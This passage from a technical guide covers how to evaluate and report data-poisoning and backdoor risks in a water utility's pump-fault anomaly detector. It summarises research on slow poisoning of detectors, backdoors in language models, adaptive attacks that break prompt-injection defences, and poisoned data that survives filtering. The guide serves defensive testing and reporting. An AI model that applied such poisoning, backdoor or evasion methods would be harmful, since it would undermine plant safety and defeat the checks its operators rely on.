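If p = 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of n = 3,000 has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of them. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one false record, a reviewer needs a sample of roughly 3/p. Reese and colleagues mention attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.005% of the data. At that level, the reviewer would need about 60,000 records.

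The calculation assumes the reviewer recognises every false record she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the chance of missing the poison in a sample of 3,000 rises from 5% to 22%. If she recognises one in ten, it rises to 74%. The steelmaker's reviewer can compare the label "scratch" with a picture of a crack, so her recognition rate may be high. But a bearing temperature of 61°C that should have been 64°C looks ordinary, as would every reading in the slow attack Kravchik and colleagues described.

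A reviewer can't judge a pump from isolated moments, so she would look at charts of whole days. Eighteen months is about 548 days, and if 0.1% of the records are false, they cover roughly thirteen hours. If the attacker put all thirteen hours on the same day and the reviewer checked a random tenth of the days, she would have a 90% chance of missing them, even if she could recognise them at a glance. Software can check all the days, but it will find only the false data it can recognise.

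### Planting known poison

Testers can estimate the recognition rate with a seeded test, in which they plant known poison and count how much of it the checks catch. TrojAI was a large seeded test in which the organisers knew which of the hidden models had backdoors and the teams did not.

For the pump data, an engineer who is not one of the reviewers would copy the archive, alter 60 records in the copy and keep a sealed list of them. The reviewers would then examine a batch containing all 60, using their normal methods and without knowing which records had been changed. If they caught 48, their recognition rate would be about 80%, though with only 60 altered records the true rate could plausibly lie between 68% and 88%. At 80%, reviewers checking a random sample of 3,000 records from an archive with 0.1% poisoned records would miss all the poison about 9% of the time. After the test, the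 utility would delete the copy so that nobody trains a live detector on it by mistake.

A seeded test of a model scanner works in the same way, and the utility may already have the models for it. The poisoning test described earlier produces twenty poisoned detectors and five clean ones. Someone can shuffle these, remove the labels and give them to whoever runs the scanner. Five clean models are too few to measure false alarms, so it would be worth training more, using different seasons of data and different learning rates to match the variation in real retraining. Even if the scanner flags none of twenty clean detectors, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

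The main weakness of seeded tests is that the catch rate applies only to the kinds of poison that somebody thought to plant. If all the seeds are crude temperature spikes, a rate of 95% is no evidence about slow drift. Whoever plants the seeds should therefore include several kinds and report a separate rate for each, since an average would hide the kind that reviewers never catch.

### What a clean result is worth

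A clean scan is some evidence that a model isn't poisoned, but the remaining risk depends on how likely the buyer thought poisoning was beforehand. Suppose a scanner catches 88% of poisoned models, about the rate in the Microsoft trial, and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the utility thinks one model in a thousand from a reputable supplier is poisoned, a clean scan lowers the chance to about one in 8,000. If it thinks the chance is one in five, perhaps because the supplier has just discovered an intruder on its training servers, a clean scan still leaves about a 3% chance that the model is poisoned.

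If the scanner flags a model from the reputable supplier, the chance that the model is really poisoned is only about one in 58. For the supplier that had the intruder, it is about four in five. All these figures hold only if the scanner works as well on pump detectors as on language models, which nobody has measured. If a supplier is capable of building the signature backdoor, a scan that only sends inputs and reads outputs would practically never catch it.

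A report should therefore claim at most "no poisoning found by these methods", and it should name the methods and their measured catch rates. It should not describe a model as "free from poisoning" or "verified clean". For the pump detector, an acceptable statement might be: "A trigger search and a comparison of weights found no poisoning in the model file with this hash. In a blind trial, the same methods caught 17 of 20 planted backdoors, all of them fixed patterns in the motor current, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models." A reader can see from this that nobody tried a trigger in the vibration signal. If there was no blind trial, the report should say so, because a scanner that never finds anything would also produce the result "no poisoning found".

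Two kinds of evidence would narrow the dispute. The first is a proof extending the stronger result of Goldwasser and colleagues to ordinary networks, in which training adjusts every layer. Even a scan with full access to the weights would then offer little protection against a skilled and dishonest supplier, and plants would have to rely on provenance or train their own models. The second is a set of trials on dozens of real sensor models and inspection cameras, with backdoors planted by people who have no stake in the scanner. These trials would cost less than most of TrojAI's later rounds, since the models are small. They could also settle the matter for plants sooner, because a scanner that misses crude backdoors in pump detectors is of no use to a water utility, regardless of the theoretical result.

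## Whether a test result predicts what a stronger attacker could do

When a poisoning attack on the pump detector fails, the utility knows only that these testers failed with this method and this much false data. Suppliers are likely to advertise such a result, so buyers need to know how well it predicts the outcome of the next attack. In one case from research on industrial anomaly detectors, largely the same researchers reached opposite conclusions within a year.

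### One detector design and two verdicts

In February 2020, Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai published *Can't Boil This Frog*, which tested the slow attack on retraining described earlier. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The data came from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore.

The researchers wrote two programs to calculate the false readings. The simpler one, interpolation, starts from readings that raise no alarm and moves halfway towards the ones the attacker wants the detector to accept. If the new readings set off the alarm, the program takes a smaller step; otherwise, the detector retrains on them and the program continues from there. The other program, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through the training run to find which change to the false readings would most reduce the detector's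 error on the planned attack.

The plant's data includes 36 recorded attacks, and the researchers chose ten that falsify sensor readings. Neither program could hide any of the ten at full strength. When the researchers scaled the attacks down, four went undetected. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of them. The fourth had stayed below the alarm threshold even without poisoning, and the detector caught it once the researchers lowered the threshold. They concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

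In December 2020, Kravchik and colleagues tried seven of the same ten attacks. With interpolation alone, all seven succeeded against a detector that looked at two consecutive readings at a time, and six succeeded against detectors that looked at ten, twenty or thirty.

One might assume that they had found a better attack, but the two programs were the same. The differences were in the set-up:

- In February the researchers used the attack values as recorded, some of which were far from normal. One false flow reading was more than twenty times the width of its normal range away from that range. In December they simulated the attacks by applying similar changes to normal data, and no reading moved by more than the width of its range.
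- In February they kept one reading in every five seconds and retrained on a stretch of normal data ten times as long as the attack. In December they first trained the detector on the whole training set, then began each retraining from that model.

Neither paper isolates the change that mattered, and the December paper does not mention the February result. The results differ most for two attacks on the water level in the first tank. In both papers, the detector monitored the same four signals, two readings at a time, with the same alarm threshold. It stopped even the weakened attacks in February but accepted them in December after one or two stretches of false data.

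The two papers' detailed results differ less than their conclusions. Both found that larger attacks generally need more false data and that a lower alarm threshold helps the defender. In many of the December tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as much false data as there was training data. Together, the papers suggest that these detectors are hard but possible to poison through a sensor. A buyer who had read only the February conclusion would have been too confident by December, even though the attack programs had not changed.

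### When the plant reacts

Both 2020 papers used recorded data, in which nothing reacts to a false reading. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added two more water datasets and then a simulated chemical plant with twenty working controllers.

In one attack on the simulated plant, the attacker overstates the flow out of the separator vessel. The controller closes the outlet valve to compensate, the liquid level rises, and the plant settles into a new balance. When the attacker stops, the true flow reading looks far too low, so the controller opens the valve. Liquid rushes into the next vessel, and the plant shuts down because that vessel is too full.

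Poisoning the detector first was difficult because the plant also reacted to the poison. A false flow reading disturbed other signals, which could raise an alarm or shut the plant down too early. The researchers therefore trained two more models for the attacker, one to predict how the other signals would respond and one to predict a shutdown. The attacker typically injected poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below 40%, and attacked only when it was above 80%.

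All four attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 stretches of false data. Without poisoning, the detector had raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, immediately before the shutdown and too late to be much use to the staff.

Kravchik and colleagues conclude that results on recorded data do not carry over to a plant that reacts. Their results also depended on the attack program. Back-gradient optimisation had generally done better than interpolation on artificial signals, but it was so erratic on the simulated plant that they used only interpolation there. A tester who had only back-gradient optimisation, the more sophisticated program, might have reported that the plant resisted poisoning.

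The attacker in these experiments had complete knowledge of the detector, so the 2022 evaluation also tried attackers with less knowledge. False data calculated for an autoencoder did not hide an attack from a convolutional network, a different type of model, in any of 70 configurations. It did reduce that network's error by a comparable amount, so more of it might have hidden an attack.

Poison carried over better when only the optimiser differed, which is the routine that adjusts the model's weights during training. The paper's text gives rates of 40% for one alternative optimiser and 28% for another, but these figures appear to count the 16 successful attacks on the original detector twice. In the detailed results, 13 and 9 of those 16 attacks carried over, or 81% and 56%. With either set of figures, a failed attack may only mean that the testers guessed the wrong model.

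### Eleven detectors, three ways to spoil the data

An attacker who works through a live sensor has to avoid setting off the alarm, but one who can edit the archive does not. The benchmark of eleven detectors by Ozbek and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers the second case with data from the same Singapore plant. They contaminated the training data in three ways:

- Random injection takes records at random from real attacks on the plant and files them as normal.
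- Similarity-targeted injection does the same with the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise adds small random errors to existing normal records. The typical error was 15% of each sensor's usual variation.

| Detector | How it judges new readings | F1 on clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Tries to reproduce thirty consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
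| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded the record's surroundings are with those of its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Measures the angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Tries to reproduce one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
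| PCA | Rebuilds the record from a few main patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based | Checks each sensor separately against its usual values | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Measures the distance to groups of similar records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Counts how many random splits separate the record from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Measures the distance from a centre calculated without extreme records | 0.726 | 0.126 |

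Random injection did the earliest damage. At a budget of 1%, it cut the F1 score of the local outlier factor detector from 0.876 to 0.398, and that of the LSTM autoencoder, the best performer on clean data, from 0.881 to 0.440. The nearest-neighbour and angle-based detectors fell to 0.335 and 0.305. Of these four detectors, all except the LSTM autoencoder judge a new record by the training records around it. If the archive contains attack records filed as normal, a new attack has close neighbours there and looks normal. PCA, by contrast, summarises the whole archive in a few patterns, which a few stray records barely change.

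The three neighbour-based detectors had worst-case F1 scores between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that always raised an alarm would score about 0.22 on this data.

Adding noise to the training data had little effect on any detector, even when 10% of the data was contaminated. A supplier who tested only noise could therefore truthfully report that its local outlier factor detector had withstood 10% contamination. A utility might then choose that detector over PCA for its better clean score, and end up with one of the detectors most vulnerable to mislabelled records. The noise result applies to only one size of error, because the researchers varied how many records they altered but not by how much. It doesn't cover a steady bias or a coordinated change across several sensors.

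An attack's name is a poor guide to its strength. At low budgets, similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection, although it sounds more dangerous. An attack record close to the overall average may still be far from the normal records that matter to a particular detector.

Ozbek and colleagues chose the final settings of both autoencoders partly by how well they withstood similarity-targeted injection at 10%. The LSTM autoencoder held up fairly well against that attack at budgets up to 5%, but random injection at 1% halved its score. The researchers attribute this to a selection rule that suits single records better than sequences. They may well be right, but good results against an attack that also guided the tuning are weaker evidence about other attacks.

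The LSTM autoencoder was close to its worst score at a 1% poisoning budget, the smallest in the study, so serious damage must begin below that. The utility can't determine from the benchmark whether a single day of false pump records, about 0.2% of the archive, would be enough to cause it.

The study used one dataset, kept the threshold-setting data clean and did not optimise its attacks, so a real attacker might do considerably more damage. However, its attacker was unrealistically strong in one respect, because the researchers split the data at random, record by record, for all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder. An injected record could come from one second before a record in the test set, which gave the attacker near-copies of the attacks that the detector later had to catch. A real attacker would rarely have such recordings before the attack, though a good simulator could supply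 something similar.

PCA may not be the safe choice for a utility. Researchers showed in 2009 that poisoning can distort anomaly detectors, particularly PCA-based ones, as Ozbek and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. An attacker who knew that the plant used PCA would presumably look up how to attack it instead of adding records at random.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose the utility discards any training record more than three standard deviations from the sensor's average. A tester who injects extreme values will find that the screening removes them all. An adaptive tester reads the rule, keeps every false value within 2.9 standard deviations so that none are discarded, and injects more of them.

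The best recent evidence of how much a stronger attack can change a test result comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompts that make a model misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

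The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes candidate prompts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. Two of the defences tried to keep the model's attention on the user's own request, for example by repeating it after any untrusted text. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the automated attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. An online red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants also found hundreds of ways past them.

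This evidence applies directly to plants that use language-model assistants, such as the one that reads Fincantieri's manuals. It applies only indirectly to the pump detector, although Nasr and colleagues say that defences against poisoning and backdoors have a similar history of failing against stronger attacks. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that took. Effort matters in a plant because an intruder without a copy of the model risks setting off the alarm with every guess.

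The December 2020 study by Kravchik and colleagues includes a defence that adds to the attacker's work but does not rule out success. It runs two detectors side by side, one looking at two consecutive readings and the other at 22, and either can raise the alarm, so the attack program had to satisfy both. For the larger of two test attacks, the program needed 62 stretches of false data, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors on their own. That increase could stop an attacker who can inject only a few stretches before somebody notices. However, the researchers tested the defence only on artificial signals and with only one of their two attack programs. A report that simply called the pair "resistant to poisoning" would omit the most useful finding, how much the attacker's work increased.

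### Why the budget needs a count as well as a percentage

Most poisoning tests express the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data, which makes results look comparable across plants when they may not be. If the pump's historian stores one record per second, it collects about 47 million records in eighteen months, and 1% of those is 470,000. In a supplier's trial on 50,000 records, 1% is 500.

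In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, so the share of the data that had to be poisoned fell sharply as the models grew. Anyone who measured that share on the smallest model and applied it to the largest would have overestimated the number of documents an attacker needed by a factor of more than twenty.

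Kravchik and Shabtai found almost the opposite in *Can't Boil This Frog*. The amount of false data their attacker needed grew nearly in proportion to the size of the training set, so the percentage of false data was a steadier measure than the amount.

A likely explanation is that a backdoor depends on a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean data, so more clean data does little to contradict it, while an attacker who wants a low tank level to count as normal has to outweigh many genuine readings that contradict this. If this is right, the number of poisoned samples is the better measure for backdoors, and their percentage of the training data is better for gradual drift. However, the 250-document result is about a crude backdoor that made the models produce gibberish, and it would take separate experiments to show whether a similar number applies to sensor models.

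The number of records an attacker needs also depends on how the utility selects its training data. Ozbek and colleagues trained five of their detectors, including the local outlier factor, on a random selection of 50,000 records to save computing time. At a budget of 1%, about 500 attack records were therefore enough to ruin that detector. If the utility also selected 50,000 records at random from its 47 million, and the attacker had added only 500, the selection would contain on average about half a false record. To get 500 into it, the attacker would have to control about 1% of the whole archive.

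Counts of poisoned samples can also mislead, because they depend on the unit. In the December 2020 tests on artificial signals, one "poisoning sample" was a stretch of 1,000 readings, so an attack that needed five samples needed 5,000 false readings. A poisoning budget is clearest when it gives the number of records, their share of the archive and the length of time they cover, such as 470,000 records that make up 1% of the archive and cover five and a half days.

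### Proof instead of attempts

Some specialists see this as a reason to stop using attempted attacks as evidence of safety. They want a robustness certificate instead, which is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change an output, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

For poisoning, one of the simplest certificates comes from partition voting, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020 under the name deep partition aggregation. For a version of the pump detector that judges one record at a time, it would work like this:

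1. The utility sorts its training records into 101 separate groups, using a rule that depends only on the record itself, such as a hash of its contents. Adding or deleting one record then never moves another to a different group.
2. It trains one detector on each group, with fixed random seeds, so that the same data always produces the same detector.
3. When a new record arrives from the pump, all 101 detectors vote for "alarm" or "normal", and the majority decides.

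Suppose 70 detectors vote for an alarm and 31 for normal. An inserted or deleted training record affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the majority and gives one to the minority, which narrows the lead by two. The number of changes that the result is certain to survive is

(70 − 31 − 1) ÷ 2 = 19

After 19 changed votes the count is 51 to 50 and the alarm still sounds, but a twentieth could reverse it. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the records, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detectors. Altering a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, because its new contents may put it in a different group, so the guarantee covers nine altered records.

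The certificate covers every possible attack with up to 19 records, which is only 19 seconds of the pump's history. Even a unanimous vote would raise that limit to only 50 records. A poisoning test at 1% uses 470,000 records but includes only a handful of attacks. Neither result is much help in predicting the effect of an unfamiliar attack with 10,000 records, which an intruder in the historian could easily carry out.

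The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time. If the vote on the next record is 53 to 48, the result is certain to survive only two changes. The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, so if 70 detectors miss a failing bearing, the certificate applies to that wrong answer.

Partition voting has drawbacks too. Each detector learns from less than 1% of the archive, roughly five days of records, so it will probably be less accurate than one trained on everything. Less accurate detectors also tend to disagree more, which narrows the voting margins that the guarantee depends on. Total training time may not rise much, because each detector trains on little data, but the plant has to run 101 detectors instead of one.

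Any step that the detectors share can invalidate the proof. If the preprocessing scripts rescale every sensor by the highest and lowest values in the whole archive, a single extreme reading changes the input to all 101 detectors. The utility would have to fix the scale in advance or calculate it separately for each group. The supplier's partly trained model is a bigger problem, because a backdoor in it would reach every detector.

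Many plant detectors use overlapping windows of consecutive readings, which weakens the guarantee further. With windows of thirty readings that advance one step at a time, nearly every reading appears in thirty windows. If the utility divides the windows among the groups, one false reading can change the votes of up to thirty detectors. The 70 to 31 result is then not certain to survive even a single false reading.

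The utility can fix this by dividing the archive into blocks of five or six consecutive days before cutting it into windows, discarding any window that crosses two blocks, and training one detector on each block. An attacker who falsifies a whole block can then change only one vote, so the 70 to 31 result holds against about three months of continuous tampering. That would be a useful guarantee against slow poisoning. However, each detector has seen less than a week of the pump's operation. In August, the detectors trained on winter weeks may raise the alarm just because the water is warm, and close votes would become common.

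Even this guarantee assumes that false data in one block does not affect the others, which may not be true in a running plant. A false level reading makes the controller move a valve, which can change the genuine readings for hours, possibly into the next block. The utility may also retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. The current detectors then filter what enters the archive, and once poisoned they can let false data into later blocks. The mathematics remains correct, but the guarantee is expressed as a number of false records, and in a live plant an attacker can change many records by tampering with one sensor for an afternoon.

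## What a report should establish

A useful report on the pump detector records anything that could have changed the test result, because the result means little to a buyer without the conditions that produced it. Two attack programs failed against an industrial detector in February 2020 but succeeded that December, after the researchers changed the set-up. In the Idaho reactor study, a bug in the attack made a backdoor look much less reliable than it was.

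### The model, the data and the claim

The report should identify the model by its file hash, and the training data by the hash and dates of the archive snapshot. A version number is not enough, because the utility may retrain the model every month without changing it. The report should also state the configuration, which CEN-CENELEC's draft standard defines as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence a model's behaviour. For the pump detector, these include the preprocessing scripts, the data screening, the alarm threshold and the window length.

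The report should make a claim that a test could prove wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes that red teams define the quantity they want to measure under a stated threat model and treat their results as estimates of it. For the pump, that quantity could be the chance that a bearing overheats with less than six hours' warning after an attacker has altered 1% of the archive.

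Testers can also use a precise claim to work out how many runs they need. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 10%, they need 29 runs without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Five runs without a failure would only show that it is below about 45%.

### The attacker and the effort

The threat model should say what the attacker wants and knows, and which of the eight places along the data's route they can and can't reach. In the water testbed, the detector's success depended heavily on which sensors the attacker controlled.

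The report should list every attack the testers tried, including those that failed, with the working days, computing time and number of retrainings spent on each. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, warns that many defences have been tested only against unoptimised attacks, such as poisoning examples chosen at random, and that such tests can drastically underestimate the danger. The study's method, which searches for the most damaging examples, needed about 76 hours of graphics-processor time for one small benchmark. An intruder could rent that much computing fairly cheaply, so readers need to know if the testers used much less.

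Testers should also show that their attack program works, for example by running it on an unprotected model that it ought to defeat. Without this check, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the detector is strong or because the attack program is broken.

If people carried out the attacks, the report should include the instructions they were given. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking generative AI, with time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then gave one attacking program 45 versions of its instructions and launched 22,500 attacks on five language models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of the harm, and less often when they defined it. They call results reported without the instructions "uninterpretable". That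 may be too strong for a poisoning test with fixed steps, but a red team whose instructions mention only the data historian will probably never try to trick the supplier's engineers.

### Results for every attack and budget

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models that classify rows of a table, has a layout worth copying. It tests poisoning at seven budgets from 0 to 20%, with five runs at each, and reports the mean and, in places, the spread. For evasion, it compares the optimised changes with random noise of the same size, which shows how much of the damage came from the attacker's method.

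Each poisoning budget needs its own result because a small increase in poisoned data can make an attack succeed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted a backdoor in a small add-on to a language model. With 10 poisoned examples the backdoor worked 1.7% of the time, and with 25 it worked every time, while accuracy on clean data hardly changed. These figures come from one run at each budget, so the jump may occur at a different point in other runs, but a tester who stopped at 10 would have called the model resistant. Testers should increase the budget until the attack works or the budget exceeds what the attacker could plausibly control, and report which happened.

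*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls it misleading to average attack success rates over randomly chosen targets, because some targets are much easier to attack than others. For the pump, the targets are the faults an attacker might want to hide. A slow rise in temperature at low load may be easy to hide, while a sudden seizure may be almost impossible to hide, so the report should give a result for each fault and identify the one that is easiest to hide.

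The main results for one fault might look like this. The figures are invented, and "timely" means at least six hours before damage.

| Altered records | Share of archive | Time covered | Timely warning, mislabelled records | Timely warning, adaptive drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| 47,000 | 0.1% | 13 hours | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 240,000 | 0.5% | 2.7 days | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
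| 470,000 | 1% | 5.5 days | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 1.4 million | 3% | 16 days | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

"Mislabelled records" are readings from a failing bearing that were labelled as normal. "Adaptive drift" is a rise in the recorded temperature that the testers made gradual enough to pass the data screening. The row for zero shows that the detector works when nobody attacks it.

### What the attack did to the plant

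Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams concentrate on the model. A maintenance manager can learn little from a fall in F1 from 0.88 to 0.44, so the report should state whether the pump would seize, overflow a tank or stop without warning, and which other safeguard would have acted. If a separate temperature trip would have stopped the pump, the harm is an unplanned stoppage whose cost the utility can estimate.

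The report should also record who or what noticed the attack, and when. An attack that needs sixteen days of false readings is much less worrying if a technician questions them on day three. Tests on a copy of the archive can't measure this, because nobody works with the copy. Reports on such tests should mark detection as "not assessed", so that readers don't assume nobody would notice the attack.

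Recovery time runs from the first suspicion until the plant has a detector it can trust again. The utility has to find the last clean date in the archive, remove the false records, retrain and check the result. The report should give a separate time for each step, because retraining may take ten minutes and finding the last clean date three weeks.

The last step needs a test. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned training data for language models that survived eleven defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Nobody has shown this for pump readings, but the result is a good reason to repeat the attack's target test on the retrained detector before declaring the incident over.

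### Omissions, fixes and retests

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) states the limits of its tests. It covers two representative attacks on three simple types of model, chosen because they are transparent and need little computing. It leaves out defences to concentrate on comparing the attacks, and it lists several attacks it did not test, including clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the inputs but leaves the labels correct.

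A plant's report should also give a reason for each omission, so the buyer can tell whether it leaves a risk. If the testers skipped the vibration sensor because the detector doesn't read it, the gap is harmless. If they skipped the supplier's pre-trained model because the supplier refused access, the buyer still has a risk to deal with.

For each weakness, the report should record the fix, the person responsible and the result of a retest that includes both the original attack and a version adapted to the fix. It must also keep the results from before the fix. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that many evaluations omit how often the attack succeeds without the defence, so readers can't tell what the defence contributed. It also found that many defences make models less accurate even without an attack, so the retest should also test the model on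 ordinary faults.

### Two conclusions from one test

Suppose the table above came from a test in October 2026. A supplier might summarise it like this:

> Our experts extensively red-teamed the pump-fault detector. It gave timely warnings in 83% of attacks, which shows that it is robust to poisoning and safe to use.

An exact conclusion would be longer:

> Two testers spent 15 working days trying to make the pump-fault detector (model and archive hashes in Annex A) raise its alarm late when a bearing overheats. They knew the detector's design and the screening rules, and could replace records in the historian export but change nothing else. With up to 0.5% of the archive altered, the detector gave at least six hours' warning in all 20 runs. Mislabelled records had no effect at 1% or 3%. Adaptive drift prevented a timely warning in 2 of 5 runs at 1% and in all 5 at 3%, and the screening flagged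 none of it. In simulation, the separate temperature trip stopped the pump every time. We did not look for backdoors in the supplier's pre-trained model, because the supplier did not give us access. We did not assess whether staff would notice the attack. These results will no longer apply after the next retraining unless the new model passes the checks in Annex B.

The supplier's wording goes wrong in almost every clause:

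- "Our experts carried out extensive red teaming." Two people spent three weeks altering records. Nobody tried to break into the historian, so this was an adversarial test and not a red-team exercise.
- "The pump-fault detector." The supplier sells the same product to other plants, but their detectors learned from other data. The hashes limit the result to one model and one archive.
- "Timely warnings in 83% of attacks." The detector did give a timely warning in 33 of the 40 runs with altered data. But half of those runs used an attack that never worked. If the testers had added 40 runs with harmless noise, the figure would have risen to 91% without any change to the detector.
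- "Robust to poisoning." This covers every attack, every amount of false data and every attacker. The testers tried two attacks with one kind of access, and one of the attacks succeeded every time at 3%.
- "Safe to use." In the runs where the detector failed, the temperature trip protected the pump. A customer without a trip could lose the pump.

The exact version is less attractive as marketing, but an operator can act on it. The utility now knows it needs a check on slow temperature changes and should keep testing its trip.

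### What existing reports record

Reports from automated tools record some of this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a platform that accepts a goal in plain language, runs the attacks and writes up the findings. Each finding has six fields: severity, a score for how fully the model complied, the evidence, details of the attack, tags for published security frameworks, and a link to the full exchange.

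The European draft standard, prEN 18282, has a separate clause on documentation, whose headings in CEN-CENELEC's contents list are general requirements, relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, cybersecurity risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use. The table compares both with what a poisoning report needs.

| Item | Fields in the platform's findings | Documentation headings in prEN 18282 |
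|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Model identifier, in the linked record | Probably "relevant circumstances" |
| Snapshot of the training data | None | None of its own |
| Threat model | Attack strategy, but not the attacker's access to a plant | "Threats" |
| Poison budget | None | None of its own |
| Results | Score and severity | "Technical measures and testing" |
| Effect on the plant | None | Probably "cybersecurity risks" |
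| Detection and recovery time | None | Probably "technical measures and testing" |
| Fixes and retests | None | Probably "technical measures and testing" |

The platform's fields suit attacks on a chatbot, which involve no training run to record. The draft standard's testing clause has a heading for poisoning resistance, but none of its documentation headings mentions poisoning. A supplier could fill in all the documentation headings without reporting the poison budget, unless the text below them requires it.

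The platform's case study also shows why a report has to define success. Dheekonda and colleagues report a headline attack success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, a language model from Meta. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) got full compliance, 20 got partial compliance and 253 ended in refusal. The 85% seems to be the 573 recorded findings divided by the 674 attacks. If so, it includes 152 refusals, which is also the number of findings rated low severity. A human reviewer can reclassify findings, and the platform then recalculates its totals, but someone who read only the headline rate would overestimate full compliance by about 25 percentage points. A poisoning report could mislead in the same way if it counted both missed alarms and slightly lower F1 scores as "success".

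Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, found that attack success rate is the field's standard measure. They warn that the rate applies only to one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it, so they suggest repeating the runs. They also want records that link each finding to its fix. For each run, they would keep the prompt, the output, the judgement and a tag for the violation, which again suits a chatbot. They mention poisoning mainly in lists of known risks.

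Until standard templates improve, buyers can write the missing items into the contract. The most important are probably the data snapshot, the poison budget (stated as a count, a share and a length of time), the retraining settings, and the date the results expire.

### How long a report stays valid

Different parts of a report expire at different times. A scan result applies to one model file and lapses when the utility replaces that file. A poisoning test also provides evidence about the training process, so it may stay useful through several retrainings if the scripts and the kind of data don't change. A finding that a contractor's laptop can edit the maintenance log holds until somebody changes that access. A single expiry date such as "valid for twelve months" doesn't reflect these differences, though a yearly limit is still sensible in case nobody notices a change.

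| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data with the same scripts | A short automatic check, and the full poisoning test if the model fails it |
| A new, moved or recalibrated sensor | Evasion and poisoning tests in which the attacker controls that sensor |
| A supplier update to the model or a library | The search for backdoors, and all tests of models built on the update |
| New preprocessing, screening or alarm threshold | The poisoning test, with attacks adapted to the new rule |
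| New remote access or a new contractor | The red-team exercise, then the poisoning test if the attacker could now alter more data |
| A newly published attack on this type of detector | That attack |
| An intrusion | A review of all data since the last trusted date, then the full set of tests |

Few utilities could afford a new full report after every monthly retraining. A practical alternative is to test the training process thoroughly once and then check that each new model stays within the limits of that test. The test should simulate a year of retrainings in sequence to cover the slow attack that Kravchik and colleagues described.

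Before each new model goes live, software would then:

1. confirm that the scripts, settings and supplier's model have the same hashes as in the report
2. run the new model on a fixed set of recorded and simulated faults, which the utility keeps offline and never uses for training
3. compare its alarms with those of the model in the report, as well as with last month's
4. keep the old model running if any check fails.

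Comparing each new model with the model in the report is meant to catch slow poisoning. Suppose the utility accepts a new model if its alarm temperature has moved by less than 1°C since last month. An attacker who moves it by 0.5°C each month passes every check and shifts it by 6°C in a year. Wear can cause a similar change, so when the total change reaches a limit, an engineer should measure the bearing with a separate instrument before accepting a new reference model.

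Some models update themselves after every reading, so they have no finished version to test. The simplest solution is to let a copy learn continuously while a fixed version makes the decisions. Once a day or once a week, the plant runs the same checks on the copy and then uses it to replace the fixed version. If a plant can't do this, its report can only describe how the learning process behaved during the test and shouldn't make claims about the model running today.

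Assumptions about the attacker's skill also go out of date. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks, the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", an exercise focused on operational technology. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The simulated networks had no active defenders and the model started with access, so this is weak evidence about a well-defended plant. Even so, a report that dismisses an attack because few people have the skill for it should date that judgement and schedule a review at least yearly.

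### Who sees the details

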